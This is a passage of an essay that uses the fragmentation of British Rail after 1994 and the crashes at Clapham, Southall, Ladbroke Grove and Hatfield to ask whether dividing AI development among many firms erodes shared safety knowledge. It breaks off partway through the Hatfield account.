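# Does splitting AI among many firms erode safety knowledge? Lessons from British rail privatisation

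## How British Rail was divided, and the question this raises for AI

British Rail was state-owned and ran nearly all of Britain's main line railway from 1948 to the mid-1990s. It owned the track, signals and trains, employed the people who operated and maintained them, and had its own research centre. From April 1994, the government broke it up under the Railways Act 1993 into about 100 track, train, leasing and maintenance organisations. By 1997 nearly all of them were privately owned. Fatal crashes followed at Southall, Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield and Potters Bar, and people have argued ever since about how much the break-up contributed to them.

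Firms that build AI systems divide their work too. A model provider trains the model, a platform hosts it or connects it to other software, and an application developer builds the product that people use. Does dividing one system among many firms erode what the industry knows about its own failures, so that warnings don't pass between companies and no one is responsible for the whole system? No published study appears to compare the two industries directly, so any conclusion about AI drawn from the railway evidence is an inference.

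"Safety knowledge" here means what people and records in an industry know about how its systems fail and how to prevent failure. For example, a signalling engineer may know that an old wire, left in place when a new one is installed, can hold a signal at green with a train standing just beyond it. Hazard information is a specific warning that someone could act on, such as a driver's call to say that a signal has just shown green when it should have shown yellow. Incident learning means finding the underlying causes of an accident or near miss and changing practice wherever the same causes exist. If one depot finds a wiring fault, for instance, every depot changes the way it tests wiring. Integrated safety responsibility exists when one identifiable body is answerable for the safety of the whole system, including the interfaces where its parts meet. The classic interface on a railway is the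 point where a wheel touches a rail. A firm that is responsible only for the wheel has little reason to consider the damage it does to the rail.

### What British Rail held in one place

Before privatisation, British Rail's engineering and operations departments split the day-to-day responsibility for safety, and the chairman of the British Rail Board was ultimately responsible for all of it, according to Kemp in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*. Any department could take a hard problem to the Railway Technical Centre in Derby, where researchers had studied problems such as how repeated wheel loads crack rails. When two departments wanted incompatible things from a design, the engineers traditionally met until they reached what Kemp calls the "least bad compromise".

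Staff also carried knowledge from one job to another, because British Rail filled its supervisory and most of its managerial posts from its own ranks. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the report of the public inquiry into the deadliest crash of British Rail's last years, describes this policy. For example, Maurice Holmes ran operations before he became the first director of safety, and Geoffrey Bailey tested signalling on the Western Region before he led the testers on the Southern.

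A single chain of command could also settle disputes. The Railway Inspectorate, the state's railway safety inspectors, had recommended fitting hammers in certain carriages, and the director of the business concerned refused. Holmes intervened and the refusal was reversed. Hidden thought this a rather minor example for Holmes to have chosen, and it was, but it shows clearly that someone inside the organisation had the authority to agree on everyone's behalf.

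Even before it was divided, British Rail did not always use what it knew. Kemp, who blames much of the Hatfield crash on the way the government privatised the railway, concedes that British Rail had never managed the interaction between wheel and rail particularly well. Its researchers in Derby had worked on rail cracking, but their knowledge did not reach the people buying the trains, and British Rail never included the problem in its specifications for new locomotives and carriages.

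### Clapham Junction, 1988

The same gap led to the deaths of 35 people on the morning of 12 December 1988. A crowded commuter train came round a curve south of Clapham Junction station in London and ran into the back of a stationary train. The signal behind the stationary train should have turned red but had not. Fifteen days earlier, a technician working on a large scheme to renew the signalling around Waterloo had left an old wire in a relay room connected at one end and loose at the other. Later work on the relay next to it disturbed the loose end, which touched its old terminal and fed current into the circuit, so the signal could no longer detect a train.

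Nobody did the standard check for this, an independent wire count, in which someone other than the installer counts the wires on each terminal against the drawing. Hidden explains why in his report, and his explanation is useful for the present question because British Rail had already met the fault and correctly worked out the remedy.

In November 1985, three years before Clapham, new signalling near Oxted in Surrey failed dangerously three times within days of coming into use. In one of the failures, a false feed of current let a signal show green when it should not have, and a wire count would have caught the fault. Robert Davies, the engineer who investigated, wrote to the heads of all four signalling depots on the Southern Region in February 1986. He told them that the lessons were fundamental and applied beyond the depot at fault, and that every new or altered installation needed a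 full wire count. He then went through the report with the four heads at a meeting, so the hazard information was circulated reasonably well.

A full written instruction on testing, which managers had called urgent, took eighteen months to appear. Gordon Callander, who did the testing on the Waterloo scheme, found it in his tray, glanced through it and filed it. Bailey, whom the region had appointed specifically to raise the standard of testing, believed the instruction would not come into force until after a trial at another site, and that trial had still not happened when the Hidden inquiry reported. He also had what he called a "blind spot" about wire counts, and left them out when he drafted a checklist for the new instruction. Davies put them back in without asking him why he had omitted them. This suggests that moving managers around an organisation also moves their blind spots. In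 three years the region ran no training course on testing.

A final warning came on 14 June 1988, six months before the crash. A driver waiting at a red signal near Queenstown Road station saw it change to green, although he knew that a train was only just ahead. He reported it, and Bailey investigated and found the causes. Management responded by starting disciplinary proceedings against the man who had tested the work, but the proceedings came to nothing. No one asked what the incident implied about testing elsewhere.

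Hidden also traced how warnings were lost as they moved up the organisation. The law required British Rail to tell the Railway Inspectorate about a signalling failure only if it had caused an accident. The Oxted failures had hurt nobody, so reports of them stayed inside the signalling department. A failure at East Croydon the same month had ended in a collision, so it was reported through the regional general manager's office. The region's computer system put every dangerous signalling failure into one category, from a dead bulb on a signalman's panel to a signal that did not respond to trains. Clifford Hale, the region's chief signalling engineer, believed from the totals that things were improving, but inadequate testing had caused five failures a year from 1985 to 1987. Senior managers above him were preoccupied with drivers passing red signals, which had risen to about 800 cases a year.

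Hidden concluded that the crash would not have happened if British Rail had learned the lessons of Oxted. He found that everyone who spoke of safety did so sincerely, but he wrote of the department that "the appearance was not the reality."

Clapham mostly supports the defenders of the break-up. A unified railway had the knowledge, the warnings and one board responsible for all of it, and still failed, so common ownership does not produce incident learning by itself. But British Rail in 1988 was less unified than it looked. Its five business sectors, such as Network SouthEast and InterCity, cut across six operating regions and bought services from them. A reorganisation in May 1988, the signalling department's fourth since 1982, aimed partly to strengthen that contractual relationship. Hale had proposed a gentler version that kept his central testing team, but his superiors rejected it, and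 one tester in each of three areas replaced the team. Any investment in safety also needed one of the five sectors to sponsor it. Holmes warned in January 1988 that the new business culture was eroding safety standards. He had in mind schemes such as automatic train protection, which brakes a train if its driver does not.

This evidence is weak. Hidden declined to judge which form of organisation would have been best, though he did criticise the upheaval that the reorganisations caused. The central testing team had trained nobody in its two years of existence, and the failure to learn was worst between 1985 and early 1988, before the last reorganisation. The more useful finding is that no one at British Rail had effective control of the whole Waterloo scheme. Hidden recommended that every new project should have one clearly identified person in overall charge.

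The unified railway did give the government one organisation to hold responsible for making changes afterwards. Hidden made 93 recommendations, and the Transport Secretary told Parliament that he wanted British Rail to act promptly on all those addressed to it and report back within three months (Hansard, 1989). The effects lasted. Simon French, chief inspector of the independent Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), called Clapham a turning point in his comments on RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018). That report concerned a collision at Waterloo in August 2017, where staff had again added wiring without the safeguards that testing standards required. RAIB feared that the industry was beginning to forget what Hidden had taught it. Safety knowledge also fades with time, and 29 years had passed since Clapham.

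### Who owned what after 1994

The politicians who launched the break-up wanted competition. The Independent's *CHAOS MADE SIMPLE* credits Malcolm Rifkind, an earlier Transport Secretary, with the political push, free-market think tanks such as the Adam Smith Institute with the ideas, and the government adviser Sir Christopher Foster with much of the design. As the newspaper pointed out, the result was rather little competition. The track remained a monopoly, and the government ruled out rival trains on the same routes, fearing that nobody would otherwise bid to run them.

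The main pieces were these.

| Function | Who held it after the split |
|---|---|
| Track, signals and stations | Railtrack, state-owned from April 1994 and on the stock market from May 1996 |
| Maintaining and renewing track | Thirteen companies, later in the hands of engineering and construction groups |
| Owning passenger trains | Three leasing companies |
| Running passenger trains | Twenty-five train operating companies, each with a franchise for a fixed term |
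| Railway research | British Rail's research arm, bought by AEA Technology in 1996 |
| Awarding franchises and subsidy | The Franchising Director, a public official |
| Regulating charges and access to track | The Rail Regulator |
| Regulating safety | The Health and Safety Executive, which included the Railway Inspectorate |

After the split, a leasing company owned a train's wheels, and a train operating company rented and ran them. Railtrack owned the rail. One contractor inspected and repaired it for Railtrack, and a second might replace it. Under British Rail, an engineer with a question about the wheel and the rail could ask colleagues, but now he had to deal with other companies under contract.

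The change was still under way in spring 1996. According to *The railway industry in Great Britain*, the Franchising Director was close to completing five more franchises and expected to award another six over the summer and early autumn. He had just invited bidders to come forward for seven more and had not yet begun on the last five.

### Contracts, safety cases and payments for delay

The parts of the railway no longer had a common boss, so the designers of privatisation used three instruments to coordinate them. On paper, the arrangement was serious.

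Railway Group Standards were mandatory technical and operating rules for every company on the network, covering subjects from vehicle dimensions to staff conduct. A directorate inside Railtrack wrote and maintained them. They replaced many of British Rail's internal instructions.

Each company had to show its competence through a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that it could control its risks. Under 1994 regulations, Railtrack submitted its safety case to the Health and Safety Executive, and each train operator submitted one to Railtrack. Railtrack therefore judged the safety of the firms that paid to use its track. New trains needed further approval. Kemp writes that operators and leasing companies had to prove that vehicles met Group Standards, and that they normally passed this duty by contract to their suppliers, who then had to appoint an independent Vehicle Acceptance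 Body to do the checking.

Kemp objects that standards suit some problems and not others. A standard can specify the width of a gangway, and a checker can measure it. But wear between wheel and rail depends on perhaps a dozen quantities that trade off against each other, and complying with a document cannot find the best balance among them. Checkers who knew the specification did not need to understand the science behind it, and in his account many did not. He also claims that the new structure had no shared expertise and no forum for discussing such matters, and that often only the government's transport department had responsibility for both wheel and rail. That seems a little strong, since Railtrack's standards directorate was meant to serve the whole industry. But he is still right that a body that writes rules is a poor substitute for one that can make two companies redesign something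 together.

The third instrument was money, in the form of payments for delays set out in each train operator's track access contract with Railtrack. Staff traced each delay of more than a few minutes to the company that had caused it, and the contract set an expected level of delay for each side. If signal failures and track faults delayed an operator's trains more than expected, Railtrack paid the operator. If they caused less delay than expected, the operator paid Railtrack. An operator whose train broke down paid Railtrack, which compensated the other operators stuck behind it. Railtrack also owed operators compensation when it closed a line for engineering work.

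For an economist this is a tidy solution, because the cost of a failed signal, which had disappeared into British Rail's general accounts, now fell on the company that could prevent the next failure. A broken rail delays many trains, so the payments rewarded good maintenance. They also discouraged caution. An engineer who doubted a stretch of rail could order trains to slow down, but Railtrack was charged for every minute lost, while nobody's accounts recorded the accident avoided. Which effect was stronger depended on how well the company understood the condition of its rails, so the scheme relied heavily on the same knowledge that the split was dispersing. The scheme also had a subtler drawback. The contract required an inquiry into a delay only until it was clear which company was at fault, whereas learning from an incident requires finding out why it happened.

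### The risks that people named in advance

The government was warned about the safety risks before it privatised the railway. In July 1992 a minister told the House of Commons that the government was asking the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the Health and Safety Executive, to study the safety implications of privatisation and make detailed recommendations (Hansard, 1992). The Commission reported early the next year. *Rail sell-off 'could increase accidents'* (Clement, 1993) reported a warning that its chairman, Sir John Cullen (not Lord Cullen, the judge who later led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry), gave to would-be contractors at a seminar that August. He said that companies with little or no experience of railways might enter the industry, and that without adequate controls accidents could become more frequent and possibly more severe. Any outside operator would have to show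 that it could identify risks, establish chains of responsibility, maintain standards, employ competent staff and cooperate with the other companies. Ministers accepted the Commission's recommendations, and in February 1996 the government told Parliament that it had implemented them in full (Hansard, 1996).

The fullest list of what could go wrong came later, in the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), where Andrew Evans of Imperial College London reviewed restructuring in several countries. Evans warns that dividing activities such as track and train operation could leave the new responsibilities ill-defined or uncoordinated, and that safety-critical information might pass less well between organisations. He also lists inexperienced entrants, changes in working practices, and private owners who might spend less on safety to raise their profits. Another risk he mentions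 deserves more attention than it gets: established operators might protect their markets by keeping newcomers from the experience or information they needed to be safe. Evans found no evidence in the accident studies, however, that restructuring had made railways less safe.

### Two changes at once

Evans's list mixes the effects of two decisions: selling a public railway to private owners, and separating functions that a single organisation had performed. Skimping on safety for profit would be an effect of the sale. Muddled responsibilities and warnings that weaken as they pass between organisations would be effects of the separation, and could occur between two state bodies. Clapham came close to showing this between two offices of the same body. Britain made both changes within about three years, and critics of "privatisation" often mean the separation rather than the sale.

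The OECD survey lists Canada and Japan among the countries that privatised their railways, but not among those that separated track from trains. Britain did both. *The Privatisation of the UK Railway Industry*, which takes a free-market view, blames the fragmented structure that the government imposed, rather than privatisation itself, for raising costs and harming safety. It recommends a privately owned railway in which the same company controls both track and trains. Someone who favours public ownership could agree about the cause and about reuniting track and trains, but reject private ownership.

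From April 1994 until early 1996, the railway was already divided but still largely state-owned, which makes this period a small natural experiment. But fatal train crashes are so rare that two years is far too short to learn anything from them. Funding also complicates the comparison. Kemp argues that the scheme rested on an unrealistic business model that could not pay for the maintenance the track needed, and a unified railway with the same budget might have struggled too.

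The separation is the relevant part for AI, because the leading developers were private companies to begin with. But the British case does not settle whether separation will make AI less safe. Kemp points to aviation, where many separate organisations run the aircraft, airports and air traffic control, and flying is very safe. He concludes that separate ownership is not hazardous in itself and that the danger lies in how an industry manages the separation.

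## Southall and Ladbroke Grove, 1997 to 1999

Two crashes on the main line west from London's Paddington station were the first severe tests of how Britain managed the separation. The crashes, at Southall in September 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, killed 38 people. Each began when a train passed a red signal, which is called a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. In both cases people in the industry already knew about a defect that helped to cause the crash, so the inquiries could trace where each warning stopped.

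### Two systems for stopping a train

Most main line trains had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which British Rail had installed widely since the 1950s. As a train approaches a signal, a receiver under the cab passes over magnets between the rails. If the signal is green, a bell rings. If it is yellow or red, a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within two or three seconds. AWS therefore protects well against a driver who has fallen asleep. But the same horn sounds for a red signal and for a yellow one, which means that a red signal lies ahead. Once the driver has pressed the button, AWS does nothing more to stop the train.

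With automatic train protection (ATP), trackside equipment transmits the state of the signals to a computer on the train, which continuously calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If the driver exceeds that speed, the computer applies the brakes.

After Clapham, Hidden recommended that British Rail fit ATP across its network. British Rail tried it on two routes, the Great Western main line out of Paddington and the Chiltern line out of Marylebone. In 1994, British Rail and Railtrack estimated that fitting it nationally would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, and the government decided against it. The Great Western pilot continued, but nobody intended to extend it. After the break-up, part of its equipment was on Railtrack's track and the rest on trains run by the franchise holder, Great Western Trains.

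### How a warning got lost at Southall

On 18 September 1997, the AWS in one cab of a Great Western high speed train was faulty. Depot staff tested it overnight, found nothing wrong and sent the train back into service. At about 06:00 the next morning, a driver met the fault again and switched the AWS off. He had good reason, because a failed AWS applies the brakes. But after that, drivers in that cab would hear no warning horn at a yellow or red signal.

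Several people could have acted on this clear hazard information. The depot could have repaired the equipment, or Great Western's control office could have taken the train out of service or kept that cab from leading it. But the reports of the isolation got lost at the control office, and the train's repair book, in which drivers recorded faults for the depot and the next driver, was full. No one told Railtrack, whose signallers decided which trains could cross in front of others.

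Early that afternoon, the train was heading for Paddington at about 125 mph with the faulty cab in front. Ahead, at Southall, a signaller was letting a freight train cross the main line to a yard, a routine move. The signals on the approach therefore showed the usual sequence of two yellow lights, then one yellow, then red. The driver, Larry Harrison, missed both warnings and saw the red signal too late to avoid hitting the freight train. Seven people died and 139 were injured.

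The train also had working ATP, but it was switched off. Great Western did not require its drivers to use it, and not all of them were qualified to. ATP would very probably have prevented the crash. This seems to me the worst failure of the day, because AWS was out of use due to a fault, whereas someone only had to decide to use ATP.

Nearly all of this happened inside one company. Great Western ran the train, employed the drivers and managed the control office, so its own staff lost the warning, much as British Rail's signalling department had lost the lessons of Oxted. The contractual boundary mattered only where the news failed to reach Railtrack. A signaller who knew that an approaching express had no AWS might have held the freight train back until the express had passed, though the rules did not clearly require him to. Railtrack's rules also did not plainly forbid running an ordinary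 passenger train at full speed with its AWS isolated.

### Two years before anyone could ask in public

Soon after the crash, the government appointed John Uff, a barrister and engineer, to hold a public inquiry. He could not start hearing evidence for two years, because prosecutors had charged Harrison and Great Western with manslaughter and the inquiry might have prejudiced the trial.

The prosecution achieved little to justify the delay. Under the law at the time, a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if an identifiable senior person was also guilty of it. Great Western's failures were spread among depot staff, controllers and managers, and in 1999 the judge ruled that the manslaughter case against the company could not go ahead. Prosecutors dropped the case against Harrison. Great Western pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, and the judge fined it £1.5 million. A firm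 could therefore escape the most serious charge because no one in it knew enough, and Parliament did not replace the rule on company manslaughter until 2007.

Uff's hearings opened in September 1999. About two weeks later, while the hearings were still going on, trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, on the same line and in the area controlled by the same signalling centre at Slough.

It is hard to show that an earlier inquiry would have prevented the second crash. Uff was investigating a train with its protection switched off, whereas the AWS was working on the train that passed the red signal at Ladbroke Grove. But he would have been asking how Railtrack and the train operators shared warnings about the approaches to Paddington while they could still change what they did. The order of events was better after Ladbroke Grove, when the inquiry came before the fines. Lord Cullen's hearings began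 in May 2000, Thames Trains was fined £2 million in 2004, and Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, was fined £4 million in 2007.

### Signal SN109

Just after 8 a.m. on 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service left Paddington, passed signal SN109 at red and hit a Great Western high speed train almost head-on, at a closing speed of about 210 km/h. The collision and the fires that followed killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400, according to Turner (2024), writing for the rail regulator.

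British Rail had created the conditions for the Ladbroke Grove crash. Between 1989 and 1992 it remodelled the approaches to Paddington as six tracks that trains could use in either direction, with crossovers between them so that trains could leave quickly. The trade journal Railway Gazette called this layout the apparent root cause of the crash. Low bridges hid the signals from approaching drivers, and on the curve other obstructions repeatedly blocked the lights from view. To find the signal for his own track, a driver had to count across the row from the left or the right, and the track he was on often changed. In 1995, new overhead wires for the Heathrow Express airport service made the signals even harder to see.

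Nobody formally assessed the risk of the layout. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan source but one that gives specific details, reported that new schemes had needed such an assessment since a head-on collision at Newton, in Scotland, killed four people in 1991. It dated the first signal passed at danger (SPAD) at SN109 to 2 August 1993, eight months before Railtrack took over the tracks. Seven more drivers passed the signal at red before the Ladbroke Grove crash, and there were 67 SPADs across the Paddington area.

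Ian Murphy, a mathematician at Glasgow University, calculated the risk implied by this record for Cullen. According to *Ladbroke Grove account*, a post to a system safety mailing list that quotes Cullen's report, he used the figures for 1996 to 1998 and an underlying rate of two signals passed at danger (SPADs) a year at SN109. If SPADs happen independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. According to the World Socialist Web Site, he also put the risk of a collision at one every 14 years.

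Together, those two estimates mean that about one SPAD in 28 at that signal would end in a collision. At that rate, eight SPADs in a row would all end without a collision about three times in four. The run of harmless incidents was therefore to be expected even at a dangerous signal, and was no evidence that the signal was safe.

Signallers seem to have learned from the earlier incidents that a train passing SN109 would stop in time. When an alarm told the signaller at Slough that the Thames train had passed the signal, he waited to see whether it would stop before reaching the other line, as all eight earlier trains had done, instead of immediately radioing the driver to make an emergency stop. Railway Gazette wrote that an immediate message might well have prevented the collision.

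The proper remedy for a signal that drivers keep passing at danger is a signal sighting committee, a group that goes out and checks how the signal looks to a driver. The rules called for one after high-risk SPADs and after layout changes. Railtrack did not convene one for SN109, although the signal's record and the new wires both warranted it.

It also had two more serious warnings. On 10 November 1995, two trains collided side-on at Royal Oak, just outside Paddington. On 4 February 1998, a high speed train passed SN109 at red and stopped just short of a Heathrow Express train. Railway Gazette described the circumstances as identical to those of the later crash. The high speed train's ATP was not operational, less than five months after Southall. An inquiry into each incident made recommendations, and Cullen found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack to respond to them. Groups had formed to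 consider the problem, but "this activity was so disjointed and ineffective that little was achieved."

The Independent reported Cullen's finding that Railtrack had many groups working on similar issues, which caused confusion. A manager who heard that another group was looking at SN109 could reasonably turn to something else, so the signal could stay as it was even if no one was indifferent to the problem. In 1998 Railtrack also moved or dispensed with many of the senior staff in its Great Western zone. The new zone director admitted that the culture there had "gone seriously adrift over many years". Replacing the managers may have been a sensible response, but it also removed people who knew the history of the layout.

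The bad news did not reach Railtrack's top management either. In July 1998, five months after the near miss, its chief executive, Gerald Corbett, told a committee of MPs that the company believed Paddington was "the best protected major terminal station anywhere in the world". He may have been thinking of the ATP pilot. Cullen found the statement extraordinary, and The Independent reported that Corbett later agreed it was unfortunate.

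### What the train companies said, and what Thames told its driver

Dividing the industry did not stop train operators from warning Railtrack. In 1998, Alison Forster, the director of operations and safety at Great Western, wrote to Railtrack to ask what it meant to do about signal SN109. Railtrack could have changed the signal but did not.

Forster could tell Railtrack about the hazard and press it to act, but she could not instruct it. The two companies had no common manager who could overrule one of them, as Holmes had overruled a colleague at British Rail. The Railway Inspectorate came closest to that role. However, the recommendations after Royal Oak and the 1998 near miss also led to nothing, even though Railtrack needed no other company's permission to act on them, so it probably would have neglected a letter from one of its own departments too.

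The driver of the Thames train, Michael Hodder, also needed to know what Railtrack knew about SN109. Thames had recruited him in February 1999, and he had qualified about two weeks before the crash. According to The Independent, nobody told him that drivers had repeatedly passed SN109 at red, and his route knowledge assessment left out the section between Paddington and Ladbroke Grove, one of the most complicated on the network.

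Hodder was accelerating when he should have been braking, but Cullen accepted that he believed he had seen a signal to proceed, meaning anything other than red. The low morning sun was behind him and shone onto the signal. His AWS horn sounded and he acknowledged it, but a yellow signal would have produced the same horn, so the warning would have reinforced his mistake if he thought the signal was yellow.

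Cullen also criticised Thames for removing all the emergency hammers from its carriages, which he said "compromised the safety of passengers".

Cullen found that Railtrack did not appreciate that defects in the infrastructure could play a significant part in SPADs. The division of the industry may well have contributed to this, since the drivers worked for other companies and Railtrack could treat a SPAD as a problem of driver discipline. But before the division, British Rail also built a layout where the signals were hard to read, even though its managers had worried a great deal in the late 1980s about drivers passing red signals. Railtrack owned the signals, so the remedy had to come from Railtrack. Ian Maxwell, who worked in its standards department after the crash, recalls that ten of the recommendations in Cullen's first report, published in June 2001, dealt with whether drivers could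 see signals properly. His managers moved him from telecoms standards to revising the signal sighting standard.

### The inspectors

The Railway Inspectorate was outside all of these companies and could in principle have combined what each of them knew, but it did not. When the trains collided, it still had not finished approving the new Paddington layout, which had been in use for several years. The head of the Inspectorate conceded to Cullen's inquiry that it had lacked resources, had not pursued problems vigorously enough, and had trusted the companies it regulated too much.

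Too much trust was a particular danger under the safety case system, because an inspector who reads a safety case learns what the company believes. If the company believes that drivers cause SPADs, its safety case will describe how operators train drivers and contain little about a signal behind a bridge. The Inspectorate needed people who had looked at SN109 from the track, and in the 1990s it had too few of them.

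### Whose failures were they?

Uff cautioned that his was not an inquiry into privatisation, so his findings cannot serve as a verdict on it. Cullen dealt with the structure of the industry in a second report, later in 2001. The classification below is an inference from what the two inquiries found about these particular failures.

| Failure | Where it lay |
|---|---|
| Depot test missed the AWS fault | Inside Great Western |
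| Reports of the isolated AWS got lost; repair book was full | Inside Great Western |
| Nobody told Railtrack that the AWS was off | Between firms |
| Working ATP stayed off | Inside Great Western, within a pilot that British Rail began |
| Paddington layout had hard-to-read signals and no risk assessment | Inherited from British Rail |
| No sighting committee went to SN109 | Inside Railtrack |
| Recommendations after 1995 and 1998 went unanswered | Inside Railtrack |
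| Great Western's letter about SN109 changed nothing | Between firms |
| Signaller waited before sending a stop message | Inside Railtrack |
| Hodder did not know the signal's history | Inside Thames Trains, about a Railtrack signal |

Seven of the ten rows describe failures mainly within a single firm. This counts against the view that the boundaries between companies did most of the damage, and it is what one would expect after Clapham. The count is weak evidence, though, because the rows are not equally important and some could be classified differently. The row about Hodder is the most doubtful. Railtrack had the signal's record and Thames had the duty to train him, so someone could fairly call that a failure between firms.

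One decision is missing from the table of failures because it looked reasonable at the time, but it mattered more than most of the failures listed. In 1998 Thames considered fitting ATP to its trains and decided against it. Cullen thought this reasonable, and it was consistent with the government's earlier decision. ATP on the Thames train would have stopped it at SN109. Great Western had ATP on its own trains, but that equipment could only stop those trains from passing a red signal. It could not protect their passengers from another company's train, and Great Western had no say in what Thames fitted.

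A unified railway might have made the same choice, since British Rail had itself advised that national ATP cost too much. But it would have decided once for every train on the line, counting the passengers on both sides of a possible collision. Thames could also have counted other companies' passengers, but the structure of the industry gave it little reason to. The industry eventually avoided this problem with TPWS, a cheaper system that stops trains that pass certain red signals. The government made TPWS compulsory for every operator.

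## Hatfield and Potters Bar, 2000 to 2002

TPWS could not have prevented the next fatal crash, because the train had not passed a red signal or exceeded the speed limit. On 17 October 2000, the 12:10 from London King's Cross to Leeds was travelling at 115 mph on the Welham Green curve, just south of Hatfield, when the outer rail disintegrated. The locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track and the rest derailed. The buffet car hit two of the structures that hold up the overhead wires, and four people died. The crash injured more than 70 others.

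Railtrack owned the rail. Balfour Beatty, a construction group, inspected and maintained it under contract, and Great North Eastern Railway ran the train. A 35-metre length of the rail shattered into more than 300 pieces, according to the North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), a local history that draws on Adrian Gray's book about disasters on the line. Investigators reassembled fragments and found many cracks that had formed before the train arrived.

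### How a rail cracks

Ingenia's *Why Rails Crack?* explains that a train wheel touches the rail over an area about the size of a five pence coin. Each passing wheel squeezes the steel at that spot and drags on it as the train accelerates, brakes or takes a bend. No single wheel does visible harm, but after a great many of them small cracks form at or near the surface. Engineers call this rolling contact fatigue, or gauge corner cracking when the cracks appear on the inner edge of the rail's head. The article was written by four members of the Wheel Rail Interface Systems Authority, which the industry set up after Hatfield to bring track and train companies together on this problem.

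At first the cracks run at a shallow angle and are fairly harmless. When they reach about 30 mm they tend to turn downwards, and a break becomes much more likely. Kemp explains that when a rail is made, its outer layer cools before its core, which leaves the outside in compression and the core in tension. A crack that turns downwards therefore grows slowly through the outer layer and then quickly through the rest.

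The trains matter as much as the steel in the rails. A soft suspension lets the axles turn towards the centre of a curve, while a stiff one holds them almost parallel, so the wheels drag harder on the rail. But soft suspensions let a train shudder from side to side at speed, and the stiffness needed to prevent this rises roughly with the square of the speed. The suspension of the Mark 4 coaches in the Hatfield train was more than twice as stiff as that of the older Mark 3, and each axle carried about 15% more weight. The locomotive could pull more than twice as hard as either of the two power cars on the previous generation of trains.

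Kemp traces such choices to people with different concerns. Smaller wheels allowed lower floors, which helped wheelchair users, but they pressed on a smaller patch of rail. Infrastructure managers saved money by swapping the left and right rails when the inner edges had worn. This made the contact between wheel and rail awkward, so train designers added damping to their suspensions. Each decision was sensible by its own criteria, but nobody had the job of noticing that together they led to cracked rails.

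The Ingenia engineers found that a rail could crack even when the track and the trains were both well within Railway Group Standards, so each company could truthfully report that its own equipment complied. This is probably the most important technical finding for this report, because the divided railway was supposed to manage its interfaces through compliance with standards.

The costs and benefits of prevention also fell to different companies. Worn wheels make the cracking worse, but the firms responsible for the trains would pay to reshape the wheels, while Railtrack's rails benefited. Grease between wheel and rail reduces wear, and Kemp writes that privatisation raised doubts about whether the train operator or the track owner had to keep up the supply. After the crash it emerged that a large proportion of the devices that apply the grease were not working.

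### What Railtrack's engineers knew

Steel (2003) gives a detailed chronology of Railtrack's rules on cracking. The case, *Midland Mainline Ltd. & Ors v Commercial Union Assurance Company Ltd*, concerned what insurers owed train operators for the disruption that followed Hatfield. The judge stressed that he was not criticising Railtrack's procedures, but his account shows how slowly they changed.

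Railtrack inherited its rail inspection rules from British Rail. On the busiest track, staff had to look at the rails twice a week and test them with ultrasound every six months. In the standard test, a probe over the centre of the rail's head sent a signal down into the rail and picked up reflections from any flaw, but gauge corner cracking begins towards one side. Anyone who found this cracking only had to report it, so that the rail could be scheduled for grinding, in which a machine removes the damaged surface.

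British Rail already had reason to think this was inadequate. In 1988, such cracks broke rails at three places, and two of the breaks derailed trains. After another large crack was found in 1993, researchers at Derby developed a test that placed the probe about 10 mm closer to the edge. In December 1995, Tony Hind, a Railtrack maintenance engineer, wrote to the engineers in all of the company's regional zones about the earlier breaks and the new test, so at least this knowledge survived the division of the railway.

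The new test was slow to become a routine requirement. In April 1999 Railtrack told its zones to use it every three months wherever cracks were visible, but the same revision weakened another safeguard. Hind had said that any defect found by the new test required a 20 mph limit and a new rail within 36 hours, whereas the 1999 rules required this only if both tests showed a significant flaw. A month later the zone engineers discussed a rail that had broken at Hemel Hempstead after receiving every inspection the standard required. Its cracks had been invisible to the eye, so nobody had used the new test.

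On 12 December 1999, ten months before Hatfield, David Ventry, Railtrack's head of track asset management, wrote to warn all zone track engineers that these defects were "rapidly increasing on our high speed and high tonnage routes" and would break rails if allowed to develop. He attached stricter instructions for when the ultrasonic signal did not return from the bottom of the rail, since shallow cracks could hide deeper ones. Kemp reports that the Hatfield investigators saw a letter of December 1999, presumably this one, warning that Railtrack's specification did not adequately guard against this kind of fatigue.

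In March 2000 the zone engineers put off discussing the problem until their next meeting, although some feared that it was getting out of control. In April they considered a paper on grinding, and Ventry said that the emphasis for now was on collecting and understanding the data. In July they learned that 917 rails had broken in the past year, about 20% more than the year before, and they were unsure why. Two months before the crash, the Rail Regulator, Tom Winsor, published a report expressing alarm about broken rails. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record*, it found that Railtrack had tolerated "large numbers of defects" and performed significantly worse than comparable networks.

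On 26 September, Simon Hardy, another Railtrack engineer, finally presented specific limits to the group. If a crack was longer than 30 mm, staff should clamp the rail and replace it within seven days. If they could not clamp it, they should slow trains to 20 mph and replace the rail within 36 hours. The Hatfield crash happened three weeks later. Two days after the crash, Railtrack made largely similar rules mandatory at the worst known sites.

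It was reasonable to collect data before rewriting a national standard, and the science was incomplete. The Independent's *Experts say they don't understand cause of accident*, published the week of the accident, quoted the Health and Safety Executive describing the problem as "yet to be fully understood". But Railtrack could have adopted a cautious limit while its engineers studied the cause, as it did immediately after the accident. The delay occurred inside one company, among engineers who met regularly and understood the subject, much like British Rail's eighteen-month wait for a testing instruction after Oxted.

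### The rail at Welham Green

Railtrack also knew about the defect on this curve, though sources disagree about when someone first spotted it. Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* says 11 months before the crash, while the prosecutor at the later trial said 21 months.

After a cracked rail in Durham caused wide concern in late 1999, Railtrack's engineers reviewed the whole East Coast Main Line and placed the curves at Hatfield and Welham Green among their highest priorities. They planned to replace the rail at Hatfield first and start at Welham Green in May 2000. They then decided that Welham Green was urgent and moved it to April. The new rail arrived on 28 April, but work at Hatfield overran, the date for Welham Green slipped repeatedly, and the new rail lay beside the old one for six months. Steel says the replacement was due to start six weeks after the crash, while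 Gray mentions dates as late as the start of 2001.

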